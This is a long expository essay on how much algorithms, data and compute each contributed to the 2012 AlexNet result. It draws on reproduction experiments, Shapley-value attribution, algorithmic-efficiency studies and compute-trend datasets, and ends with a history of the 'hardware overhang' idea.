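Mistakes fell from 82 to 32 on the 2,007 test digits, far more than chance would explain. The effects of the individual changes are less certain. With about 80 mistakes, chance alone could produce a difference of about nine, enough to account for the first change's effect and roughly enough for the second's. Karpathy also reported results for every change on the same test digits, so the final count may be slightly too low.

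Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville single out cross-entropy and the ReLU in their textbook, but neither change improved this network much. Cross-entropy brought the training error to zero without improving the test error. Karpathy checked ReLUs separately in the original network and found no substantial gain, so he credits most of the last step to dropout. The old network already classified more than 99% of its training images correctly, so it had little to gain from methods that make fitting easier. Shifts and dropout helped because they reduce overfitting. The relative value of these methods could be quite different on 1.2 million photographs, where fitting the training set takes days.

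Together, the changes made training take almost four times as long. On the 1989 workstation, that would have meant nearly twelve days instead of three, which would have been feasible for LeCun's group. For this task at least, better methods could have cut the error by about 60% without new hardware. But Karpathy could not find further improvements. He notes that later inventions such as batch normalization matter mainly in much larger networks. A miniature vision transformer, a newer type of image network, did worse than the CNN at about the same size and amount of computation. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

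He also tried more data, with about seven times as many digits.

| Test error | 7,291 digits | 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Modern methods | 1.59% | 1.25% |

The extra digits reduced error by 1.35 percentage points with the old methods but by only 0.34 with the modern ones, because shifts and dropout had already dealt with much of the overfitting. The run with old methods and more data also used more computation. It made 100 passes through 50,000 digits, so the network processed 5 million images instead of 168,000. The 1.35-point reduction therefore combines the effects of seven times the data and thirty times the computation.

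### Who gets the credit when causes work together

Karpathy's four results also show why it is hard to assign each cause a percentage. Data accounts for 48% of the total improvement if it is added first and 12% if it is added second, even though the network and the digits are the same in both calculations.

Suppose that neither a faster computer nor a new algorithm raises a system's score on its own, but that together they raise it from 0 to 100. Whichever is added second gets all the credit, because the score stays at 0 until both are present.

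A common solution is the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. It works out what each ingredient adds in every possible order and takes the average. With two ingredients, the computer's share is

½ × (score with computer only − score with neither) + ½ × (score with both − score with algorithm only).

Here that is ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50, and the algorithm also gets 50. The shares always add up to the total and no longer depend on an arbitrary choice of order. But each ingredient gets only half the credit, although the system would have failed completely without it.

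Very different situations can lead to the same split.

| Situation | Neither | Computer only | Algorithm only | Both | Computer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are indispensable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Each adds half | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |

In the first row, a laboratory can't make any progress without the computer, while in the second it doesn't need the computer at all. Knowing only that hardware and algorithms "contributed equally" isn't enough to tell which case applies.

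The shares also depend on how finely one divides the ingredients. Suppose the new algorithm consists of two parts, such as ReLUs and dropout, and that both parts and the computer are indispensable. Counting the two parts separately, rather than as one algorithm, reduces the computer's share from a half to a third.

For Karpathy's digit experiments, the Shapley split attributes about 70% of the improvement to methods and 30% to data, including the extra computation it requires. This is a fair summary of his four results, but it doesn't explain the timing, because it gives equal weight to every order in which the ingredients could have arrived, including orders that never occurred.

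### Ten years of ImageNet results

The most direct attempt to separate the causes of progress on ImageNet uses published results instead of new training runs. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used data on 124 image classifiers, from AlexNet to the very large networks of the early 2020s. They estimated each classifier's training compute and recorded its year, number of training images and top-1 accuracy.

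They then fitted a formula in which accuracy is the product of two terms, one for compute and one for data:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Each term is a number between 0 and 1, so a shortage of either compute or data holds the whole product down. C and D stand for

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute relative to AlexNet)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images relative to AlexNet).

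The year represents the algorithms, so if a 2016 network does better than a 2013 one with the same compute and images, the formula attributes the difference to better methods. For AlexNet, the last two terms in each line are zero, so the predicted accuracy is 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%. AlexNet actually reached 61.0% without averaging over several crops of each image.

In this model, better methods were worth a doubling of compute about every nine months, though the 95% confidence interval runs from four months to 25. The effect of the year on the data term was too small to distinguish from zero. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that new methods mainly helped researchers get more out of their compute and did much less to help them get more out of a fixed set of images. They used Shapley values to divide the improvement between pairs of well-known networks.

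| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none added |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none added |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 are CNNs trained on the same 1.2 million images as AlexNet, while BiT-L and ViT-e are later networks trained on much larger collections. Algorithms account for most of the progress in the early years, and compute for most of it in the later ones. The paper's main finding is that the two contributed about equally over the whole period.

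Yosinski's experiments with a copy of AlexNet provide an independent check on the formula. Shorter training runs lowered his network's top-1 accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, and the formula gives 2.4 for the same reduction in compute. But the formula greatly underestimates the effect of reducing the data. Limiting each category to 250 images lowered accuracy by almost 17 points, while the formula gives a loss of less than one. This is probably because the formula was fitted only to networks trained on the standard ImageNet set or a larger one. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against using it far outside the range of their data, and they had to add assumptions about plausible values because the effect of training set size was so hard to estimate.

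Another weakness is that the estimated pace of progress depends on the accuracy level chosen. By their estimate, the compute required halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and about every 20 days for 88%. Early methods might never reach 88% however long they ran, so almost any success at that level counts as algorithmic progress, whereas more compute would have got them to an easier level anyway.

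The formula also treats all networks published in the same year as equally advanced in method. Laboratories with the most compute may well have had the best methods too, in which case the statistics can't fully separate the effects of compute and methods. Some methods were also designed for large machines. Vision transformers did well at the scale of the 2020s, but Karpathy's miniature version performed worse than a CNN from 1989. How much a year's new methods help therefore depends on how much compute a laboratory has.

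The main limitation is that the data begin with AlexNet, so they cover image recognition after the breakthrough but not the years that led to it. They don't support extending the trend backwards to claim that methods from 2006 would have needed about 250 times the compute (eight doublings in six years).

### When the value of a method depends on scale

Later work on language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, has worsened the problem of dividing credit between methods and hardware. This work bears only indirectly on what happened in 2012.

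*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied an approach similar to Erdil and Besiroglu's to more than 200 language models. It estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find that factor experimentally by training small networks with and without particular improvements and measuring how much compute each one saved.

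Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute when tested alone. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but combining all the improvements in one network reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9. Some of them evidently solved the same problem, as shifts and extra training digits did in Karpathy's network. The Toronto group also measured response normalization and overlapping pooling in AlexNet one at a time, so their combined benefit may be smaller than the separate results suggest.

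The group found the missing gains when it compared models at different scales. Until 2017 the usual language models were LSTMs, which read a text one step at a time. They were then replaced by transformers, which relate all the words of a passage to one another at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at many sizes. Prediction error, measured above the minimum that any model can reach, fell as C^−0.067 for LSTMs and as C^−0.093 for modern transformers, where C is the training compute. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The saving grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C.

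The advantage was a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level that the trend for notable models had reached by 2023, it is about 350 for an early type of transformer. A better rule for dividing compute between the size of a network and the amount of text contributes a further factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements together contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give about 3,360. With only 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of research might have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware from doubling every two years.

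These totals are uncertain, partly because the experiments used networks with at most 29 million weights, far smaller than the models of 2023. With the curves held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total would fall to 485 if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller and rise to 35,860 if it were 25% larger. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

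Responses to the work have mostly accepted its main point but disputed the numbers. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the earlier study, writes that the experiments considerably strengthen the case that gains depend on scale. He objects that the first version of the paper extrapolated over five orders of magnitude, and he thinks better training data explains much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, suggests that the paper may understate the role of scale. Gundlach's group assumed that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, give a constant twofold saving. Forethought cites two studies in which that saving grows with compute, reaching 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other.

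Estimates of the transformer's contribution vary widely with the method used. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes about a fifth of all algorithmic gains to it, measured on a logarithmic scale, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72%. The gap may be somewhat smaller, because the one-fifth figure is based on a sevenfold saving, and Gundlach and colleagues quote a larger saving from the same earlier study. Estimates of progress also depend on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern models appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no progress when compared with ordinary transformers.

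If image networks behaved in the same way, the speed-up from ReLUs would depend on scale, and at AlexNet's scale it could be quite different from the sixfold speed-up that the Toronto group measured in a four-layer network. Nobody has measured how speed-ups from the methods of 2012 vary with scale. The existing evidence from image recognition suggests that image networks behave differently, since the Baidu group found that better designs shifted the power law for data without making it steeper.

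Forethought adds an argument about discovery that fits the history of neural networks well. An invention that helps more at large scale is easier to notice on a large machine. With the computing power available by 2026, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, whereas a small experiment might show hardly any difference. Faster hardware might therefore have helped in 2012 in two ways, by making long runs practical and by making it easier to see which methods were worth running. The random filters that did almost as well as learned ones on Caltech 101 may be an example, although the small dataset contributed at least as much to that result as the small machine.

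### The experiment still to be done

Programmers in other fields have separated the effects of hardware and algorithms by running new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a study in which Thorsten Koch and others did this for programs that solve large planning problems, using the best programs and computers of 2001 and 2020. Computers had become about 20 times faster, while algorithms had improved by a factor of about nine for one class of problem and about 50 for another.

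An experiment to separate the causes of the 2012 result would train a network with 1990s methods on all 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, using as much compute as AlexNet. It would also train AlexNet's design with a tenth of the compute or a tenth of the images. Each network would have to beat a top-1 error of 45.7%, the best that older methods had reached on the 2010 contest images. Researchers have done only parts of this experiment.

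| Methods | Compute | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Full | Full | 37.5% top-1 error (AlexNet) |
| 2012 | About two-fifths | Full | 2.3 points worse (Yosinski's group) |
| 2012 | Reduced with the images | About a fifth | Almost 17 points worse than that (Yosinski's group) |
| 2012 | A tenth | Full | No published run known |
| 1990s | Full | Full | No published run known |

Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a rough estimate for the fourth row. With a tenth of the compute, AlexNet's accuracy would have dropped by about 6.7 points, which would still have left it 1.5 points ahead of the older methods. But their confidence interval for the effect of compute implies a drop of anywhere from 3 to 10 points, so AlexNet might instead have fallen behind them.

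There isn't even a guess of this kind for the last row. Glorot and Bengio tried sigmoid and tanh neurons on ImageNet pictures, but without convolution and with far fewer images. The Toronto group compared tanh with ReLUs only on training speed, and Cireşan's group worked with digits.

Such experiments are no longer too expensive to run. According to Epoch AI, the transformer experiments by Gundlach's group used up to about 10^18 FLOP, twice AlexNet's training compute, and the final set took three days on eight graphics cards. Making the comparison fair is harder. AlexNet was adjusted over a year, so the older methods would need a similar number of trial runs, perhaps sixty or more. Without them, a poor result could be due to poor settings rather than the methods themselves.

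The experimenters would also have to decide what counts as a method of the 1990s. Most researchers then used S-shaped activation functions and small random starting weights, and many still used mean squared error. But ReLUs and the case for cross-entropy had both appeared in print before 1990. The experiment would be worth running in two versions, one limited to common practice and one open to anything already published. If the first failed on ImageNet and the second succeeded, researchers in the 1990s would have had the methods they needed without knowing which ones to use. If both came close to AlexNet, the slow computers and small datasets Hinton complained about would be nearly the whole explanation. If both did worse than the older methods' 45.7% error rate, then something invented after 2000 was necessary, and adding the newer techniques back one at a time would show which.

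## How 2012 became the baseline for measuring AI compute

Several research groups have tracked the training compute of well-known AI systems. This is simpler than running the full experiment on what caused the 2012 result, which nobody has done. Most of these studies either begin their data with AlexNet or treat it as the boundary between a period of slow growth and one of fast growth. Both choices make 2012 look like a turning point.

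### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

The first of these series appeared in *AI and Compute*, the 2018 analysis in which Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI also estimated AlexNet's training compute. They picked results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate how much. AlexNet met all three conditions, and its paper names the graphics cards and gives the training time needed for the estimate. It was also a natural starting point because researchers seldom used GPUs for machine learning before 2012, which made training runs of this size difficult. The series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a program from October 2017 that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

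Between these two systems, training compute rose 300,000-fold. Amodei and Hernandez put the doubling time at 3.4 months, which fits:

log₂(300,000) ≈ 18.2 doublings, and 18.2 × 3.4 months ≈ 62 months.

AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero are about 61 months apart. If compute had doubled every two years, it would have risen only about sixfold in that time.

Faster chips explain little of the increase in AI compute. Until 2014 most results used between one and eight GPUs, partly because few groups had the software to train on more. From 2014 to 2016 the largest runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, which were also faster, but adding more brought diminishing returns. Researchers then found ways around that limit, such as processing much larger batches of examples at once, and Google built its own chips for neural networks. Amodei and Hernandez conclude that the growth came mainly from using more chips in parallel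 and a willingness to pay for them.

### The years before 2012

In November 2019 four OpenAI researchers, including AlexNet's co-author Ilya Sutskever, published an addendum with ten older results. The earliest was the perceptron, a simple neural network from 1959. Compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. The researchers therefore described two eras, divided at 2012, where the older data met the original series.

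The four researchers attribute the slow growth to limits on the available compute and on what people would spend. They also write that periods of excitement and disappointment about AI had little effect on compute. Ten results spread over half a century are weak evidence for that, because a lull of several years could fall between two of them. The researchers also aimed only to get the order of magnitude right in their estimates for results before 2012.

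Sevilla and colleagues assembled a much larger dataset in 2022, but only 19 of its 123 systems date from before 2010. Their trend line rises from 3 × 10^4 FLOP in 1952 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP in 2010, which is 32.6 doublings in 58 years, or one every 21.3 months. The paper's abstract rounds this to 20 months, and its conclusion gives 18. After 2010, the doubling time for most systems was 5.7 months.

The data cover 19 systems over 58 years, or about one every three years, but the average growth rate doesn't depend much on any single estimate. If the first or last estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, the doubling time would still be between about 19 and 24 months. The data can't show whether growth was steady throughout the period.

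The change in 2010 looks sharper after accounting for hardware progress. At one doubling every two years, faster hardware explains 29 of the 32.6 doublings in compute before 2010. Bigger budgets, longer runs and better use of the machines explain the rest, a factor of about 12 over 58 years. From 2010 to 2022, compute doubled almost 26 times, and hardware progress at the old pace explains six of those doublings. Graphics chips, larger numbers of chips, longer runs and bigger budgets explain the remaining factor of several hundred thousand. Some of this growth may have been catching up with hardware that was already available.

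### Was the turning point 2010 or 2012?

Sevilla and colleagues found no visible jump in the data at the transition and write that it isn't clear when the new era began. They prefer to date it from 2010 rather than 2012 because each feature people associate with AlexNet had appeared earlier.

The first is size. In 2009 Raina's group at Stanford trained a network with 100 million weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million. In 2010 Cireşan's group built digit-recognition networks with up to nine hidden layers. The paper also mistakenly counts a 2001 object detector, which was a cascade of simple classifiers, among neural networks at least as large as AlexNet.

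Researchers had also been training neural networks on GPUs since 2005, and neural networks had already beaten older methods by large margins before AlexNet entered ImageNet. Tomáš Mikolov's 2010 language model beat all its competitors on a standard test based on the *Wall Street Journal*, and CNNs from Cireşan's group won a traffic sign recognition contest.

Speech recognition had also begun to change. Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton held a workshop on deep learning for speech in 2009. Four leading speech laboratories came to favor the approach before the ImageNet result, and by 2012 they had published a joint paper supporting it.

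By 2010, training large models on GPUs was a known technique that had worked several times. Sevilla and colleagues write that it was already common that year, whereas Amodei and Hernandez call it uncommon before 2012. "Common" is too strong, because most of the known examples come from a few specialized groups, and Krizhevsky had found no program comparable to his own in 2009.

Later estimates give the 2010 date some support. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has expanded the original dataset into a database of more than 3,500 models. Epoch AI's list of notable models since 2010 includes these early entries:

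| Date | System | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Feedforward network, Montreal | 3.5 × 10^14 |
| September 2010 | CNN for toy objects, Bonn | 1.5 × 10^15 |
| September 2010 | Language model, Johns Hopkins | 5.4 × 10^16 |
| September 2011 | Committee of CNNs for digits, Lugano | 5.2 × 10^16 |
| June 2012 | Dropout network for ImageNet, Toronto | 2.7 × 10^17 |
| July 2012 | Network trained on YouTube images, Google | 6.0 × 10^17 |
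| September 2012 | AlexNet, Toronto | 4.7 × 10^17 |

Two months before AlexNet, Google's network had used slightly more compute, though the two estimates are too close to rank with confidence. The largest step in the table, a factor of 36, is between two systems from September 2010. From the Montreal network to AlexNet, compute rose more than 1,300-fold in 28 months, faster than in OpenAI's series. These systems are too few to establish a rate, but the growth had clearly begun before the contest, so AlexNet's victory can't have started it.

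The trend lines are less decisive. Only seven systems in the 2022 dataset fall in 2010 and 2011, the two years in dispute. Adding them to the old trend shortens its doubling time from 21.3 to 19.6 months, a change well within the margin of error. But the refitted line ends about seven times higher than the earlier trend would have if extended, so these systems were already rising above the earlier trend.

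Both 2010 and 2012 can be useful baselines. A few groups began training much larger networks in 2010, and in 2012 most vision researchers learned that this was worth doing.

### How the first and last years affect the trend

Sevilla and colleagues also fitted trend lines to different stretches of their data. The following results include their largest models.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
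|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2022 | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0 to 6.2 |
| 2012 to 2022 | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.7 |
| AlexNet to AlphaZero (September 2012 to December 2017) | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| AlphaZero to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| AlexNet to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.8 |

Moving the start year from 2010 to 2012 changes the doubling time by a tenth of a month, but changing the end year has a much larger effect. A series that runs from AlexNet to December 2017 has a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Extending the series to 2022 raises the doubling time to 5.7 months.

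Both halves of the AlexNet series grew faster than the whole, which is possible because the researchers fitted each line separately. The first line ends at 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the second starts at 5 × 10^19, a drop by a factor of 20. DeepMind's Go programs used far more compute than most systems of their day, so a line fitted to a series that ends with them is steeper, and the next line starts from a more typical level. The intervals are also wide, and the one for the short series includes 5.7 months, so the difference could be partly chance.

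Sevilla and colleagues consider two explanations. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or companies may have started a separate line of very expensive projects in late 2015 while ordinary systems kept growing as before. They favor the second, and estimate that the large-scale systems used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones and that this compute doubled about every ten months. They first picked the large-scale systems by eye, then set a numerical threshold to match, and they say the data can be read in other ways.

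Much depends on the estimates for the Go programs, which have changed. OpenAI's figures below come from its worked examples, except the one for AlphaGo Zero, which is derived from the 300,000-fold rise.

| System | OpenAI, 2018 (FLOP) | Epoch AI's list (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 4.7 × 10^17 |
| VGG image network, 2014 | 0.9 to 1.0 × 10^19 | 1.1 to 1.2 × 10^19 |
| Google's translation system, 2016 | 6.9 × 10^21 | 6.6 × 10^21 |
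| Xception image network, 2016 | 4.5 × 10^20 | 4.4 × 10^20 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 6.5 × 10^20 |

The first four pairs agree closely, partly because Epoch and OpenAI use the same two estimation methods. For AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI's figure is more than 200 times Epoch's. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three, so at least one of the two AlphaGo Zero figures must be badly wrong.

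With the lower figure, compute rose about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months instead of every 3.4. The lower figure also raises the estimated growth in the following years. Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had stalled because GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. By Epoch's current numbers it needed almost 500 times as much, a doubling every three and a half months, so growth sped up after AlphaGo Zero.

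Google's translation system also supports the original finding. It came four years after AlexNet, and by Epoch's numbers compute doubled every 3.5 months between them. But that estimate is also shaky. The production system had 100 to 1,000 times as much training data as the research version but went through it once instead of ten times, so Amodei and Hernandez multiplied the research version's compute by √(10 × 100), or about 32. Without this factor, the doubling time would be five and a half months.

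### Which systems and which runs to count

OpenAI chose systems partly because they had used a lot of compute, so its series covers the well-known projects that used the most. Other important results needed far less. The first transformer took about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP in 2017, or 16 times as much as AlexNet. In a series that ran from AlexNet to the transformer, compute would double every 14 months. Amodei and Hernandez also list several influential results that needed less compute than AlexNet.

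Sevilla and colleagues used a broader rule. A system had to learn from data, have reported experiments, advance the state of the art and show some mark of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations. They relied on their own judgment for systems from 2020 onwards, because these had had little time to collect citations. They also left out a few systems that used unusually little compute for their time.

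Leaving out obscure systems doesn't necessarily distort the growth rate. If the missing systems are smaller by the same factor in every decade, including them would lower the whole line without changing its slope. Uneven gaps would change the slope, and small projects from the 1960s are harder to find than small projects from 2015. Unpublished commercial systems are missing from every decade.

All of these series count only the final training run. For AlexNet, this leaves out Krizhevsky's year of trial runs, which could have taken up to 66 times as much compute as the final run, or about 3 × 10^19 FLOP. Leaving out trial runs has no effect on the measured growth rate only if the ratio of trial compute to final compute stays constant. There is no reason to expect that, because nobody could repeat a run that cost millions of dollars as freely as Krizhevsky repeated his.

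Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but probably took more over its whole development. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A March 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* is titled "Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending."

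### How much less compute it takes to match AlexNet

AlexNet is also the baseline for measuring the decline in compute needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. They mostly used public reimplementations of well-known networks, with small changes to speed up early learning, and recorded how much compute each had used when it reached that accuracy.

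Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have reduced the cost of a fixed amount of computation by a factor of 11. Together, these gains should have made matching AlexNet almost 500 times cheaper in 2019 than in 2012.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a faster halving time of nine months, but their interval of four to 25 months includes the OpenAI figure. Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 17 months, similar to the OpenAI figure, for reaching the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger image network from 2015. They found faster gains over shorter periods on other tasks. The transformer outperformed a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, and AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with an eighth of the compute within about a year. These are single comparisons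 between famous systems, so they are poor guides to a long-run rate.

The 44-fold drop gives some idea of what better methods might have achieved before 2012. Dividing AlexNet's training compute by 44 leaves about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP, slightly less than Cireşan's group used for its longest run on handwritten digits in 2010. On a 2005 Pentium 4 with Intel's library, such a run would have taken four to five months instead of 16 years. This assumes that the newer networks would have used the old chip as efficiently as AlexNet and fitted in its memory. It also assumes that somebody in 2005 could have discovered these designs, which researchers found by running many experiments on much faster machines.

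Like Erdil and Besiroglu's trend, this series can't be extended backwards from 2012. It measures efficiency as the compute an older method needs to reach a given accuracy, divided by the compute a newer one needs. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, so the compute that older methods would need is unknown. They might need a hundred times as much as AlexNet, or they might never reach its accuracy however long they ran. The untried run with 1990s methods would either measure the compute required or show that those methods can't reach that accuracy.

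Hernandez and Brown also note that their series begins only after a capability has first been achieved, when a new method may already have reduced the resources needed from infeasible to merely high. They think that new capabilities generally represent a larger share of conceptual progress than later gains in efficiency. They did not measure this, but their view is a good reason not to treat the 16-month figure as the pace of invention in the years that led to AlexNet.

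### The trend up to 2026

The faster growth that began around 2010 has continued. Epoch AI's 2024 update of the Sevilla study found that training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and it recommends that range for both notable models and the largest ones. For the later list of 428 notable models, which runs to September 2025, Epoch gives a headline rate of 4.4-fold a year (doubling every 5.6 months), but the regression table on the same page has 4.7-fold (every 5.4 months). For the largest language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives fivefold growth a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

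A calculation from two points gives nearly the same answer. The largest training run on Epoch's list is that of Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Compared with AlexNet, this is

5 × 10^26 / 4.7 × 10^17 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9,

or 30 doublings. The two systems are 12 years and nine months apart, so compute doubled about every 5.1 months. This is slightly faster than the trend for all notable models because Grok 4 is the largest of its time. If the 3.4-month doubling had continued from 2012, the largest run of July 2025 would have taken almost 2 × 10^31 FLOP, about 35,000 times as much as Grok 4.

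The estimate for Grok 4 is uncertain because Epoch AI had to base it largely on vague public statements by xAI. But an error in the last figure changes the doubling time less over nearly 13 years than it did in the five-year series. If Grok 4 had used a tenth of the compute Epoch AI estimates, the doubling time would be 5.7 months, and if it had used ten times as much, it would be 4.6 months.

Higher spending explains most of the recent growth in compute. According to *Trends in AI*, training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The product of these rates is 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute. Companies have used the money to run more chips at once and for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs and says growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop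 getting longer and developers don't add enough chips to compensate.

Estimates of training compute are less well founded for the leading models of 2026 than for AlexNet. In September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If training compute had grown fivefold a year, the largest run by then would have used more than 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Informal guesses based on data center capacity are closer to 10^27, but the developers have not published the figures needed to check them.

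The missing estimates don't show that growth has stopped, but the newest models may no longer be the ones with the largest training runs. The Transformer article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times larger than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern, but it fell short. In contrast, Epoch AI extrapolated the trend in notable models and projected that about 30 would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The first model to do so, Grok 3, appeared in February 2025.

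The recent part of the series is also less reliable than the early part because companies keep details secret. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, when a company publishes neither a model's design nor its hardware, Epoch's researchers fit curves relating compute to test scores for models where they know both, then use the undisclosed model's scores to estimate its compute. Epoch warns against using such estimates to study how compute affects performance, because they are themselves derived from performance. Other estimates rely on indirect evidence. Epoch puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, mostly by comparing it with the company's smaller models. It labels the figure speculative, a term it uses for estimates that could be about 30 times too high or too low.

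Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses a different measure of compute. It presents estimates of the total computing capacity that each of five leading developers uses for research, training and serving customers. These totals include the trial runs that the older series leave out. Comparing them with 2012 would require knowing how much computation Krizhevsky's year of trial runs took, but the figure of 3 × 10^19 FLOP is only an upper limit based on the speed of his two cards.

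## Whether 2012 released an overhang

Until 2010, the training compute of well-known AI systems grew about as fast as hardware improved, and afterwards it grew several times faster. One possible reason is that unused computing power had built up, which AI forecasters call an overhang, and AlexNet showed researchers how to use it. If an overhang existed in 2012, some of the progress that followed came from using it up, and growth in training compute should have slowed once it was gone.

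### Where the term comes from

The idea of an overhang comes from debates about human-level AI. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the argument that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would bring such AI within a few decades. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), about their talk, reports their conclusion that an early arrival would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one, because software that comes later has more cheap hardware to run on.

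The idea had its present name by the following spring. In *Future technology*, the blogger David Wood (2011) quotes a talk by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Tallinn said that hardware got further ahead with every year that passed without the right algorithm, "creating a massive hardware overhang," so the first human-level AI might start on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed.

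LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* page cites *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, for the concept of a "computing overhang." *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) defines the term as "tremendous amounts of cheap computing power" available when the software is finally ready. People could then copy the software onto existing machines until AIs outnumbered humans.

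Nick Bostrom discussed hardware in the same context in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, gives the chapter's central formula, in which the growth of a system's intelligence equals the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Unused hardware lowers the difficulty, because running a program on more machines is easier than inventing a better program. One participant in the group objected that an overhang explains a sudden advance only if the ability to use the resource also arrives suddenly, and that this sudden arrival needs its own explanation. The objection also applies to 2012, because unused graphics cards would not by themselves explain why researchers learned to use them then.

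These definitions concern hardware for running a finished system. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, likewise uses the term for when enough hardware to run many powerful systems exists before the software does. In this sense AlexNet clearly had an overhang. It needs about 1.5 billion operations to classify one image, so a Pentium 4 from 2005 could have done it in about two seconds, and there were many millions of such computers. But running millions of copies of a program that labels photographs would not have had dramatic effects. For AlexNet, the interesting question is whether hardware for training lay unused.

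No well-known account of AlexNet seems to use the word "overhang." The closest is Hsu's history for the Computer History Museum, which describes ImageNet and CUDA as niche developments "waiting for the right circumstances to shine."

### Waiting methods or idle hardware

Hsu's phrase does not specify what had delayed progress. One claim is that good methods had existed since the 1980s but computers were too slow to run them at a useful scale. On this view, researchers were already using about as much computing power as they could afford, so only the methods were going unused.

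Jeff Dean of Google supports this view in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019). He writes that many of the key ideas date from between the 1960s and the 1990s, and recalls early attempts to train neural networks on parallel computers, including his own in 1990. These researchers believed in neural networks and knew how to program the machines, so a lack of belief or skill cannot have been their main obstacle.

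The other claim is that capable graphics cards had been on sale for years before enough people knew how to train networks on them, or thought it worth trying. On this view, a lack of know-how or belief held the field back, rather than a lack of computing power.

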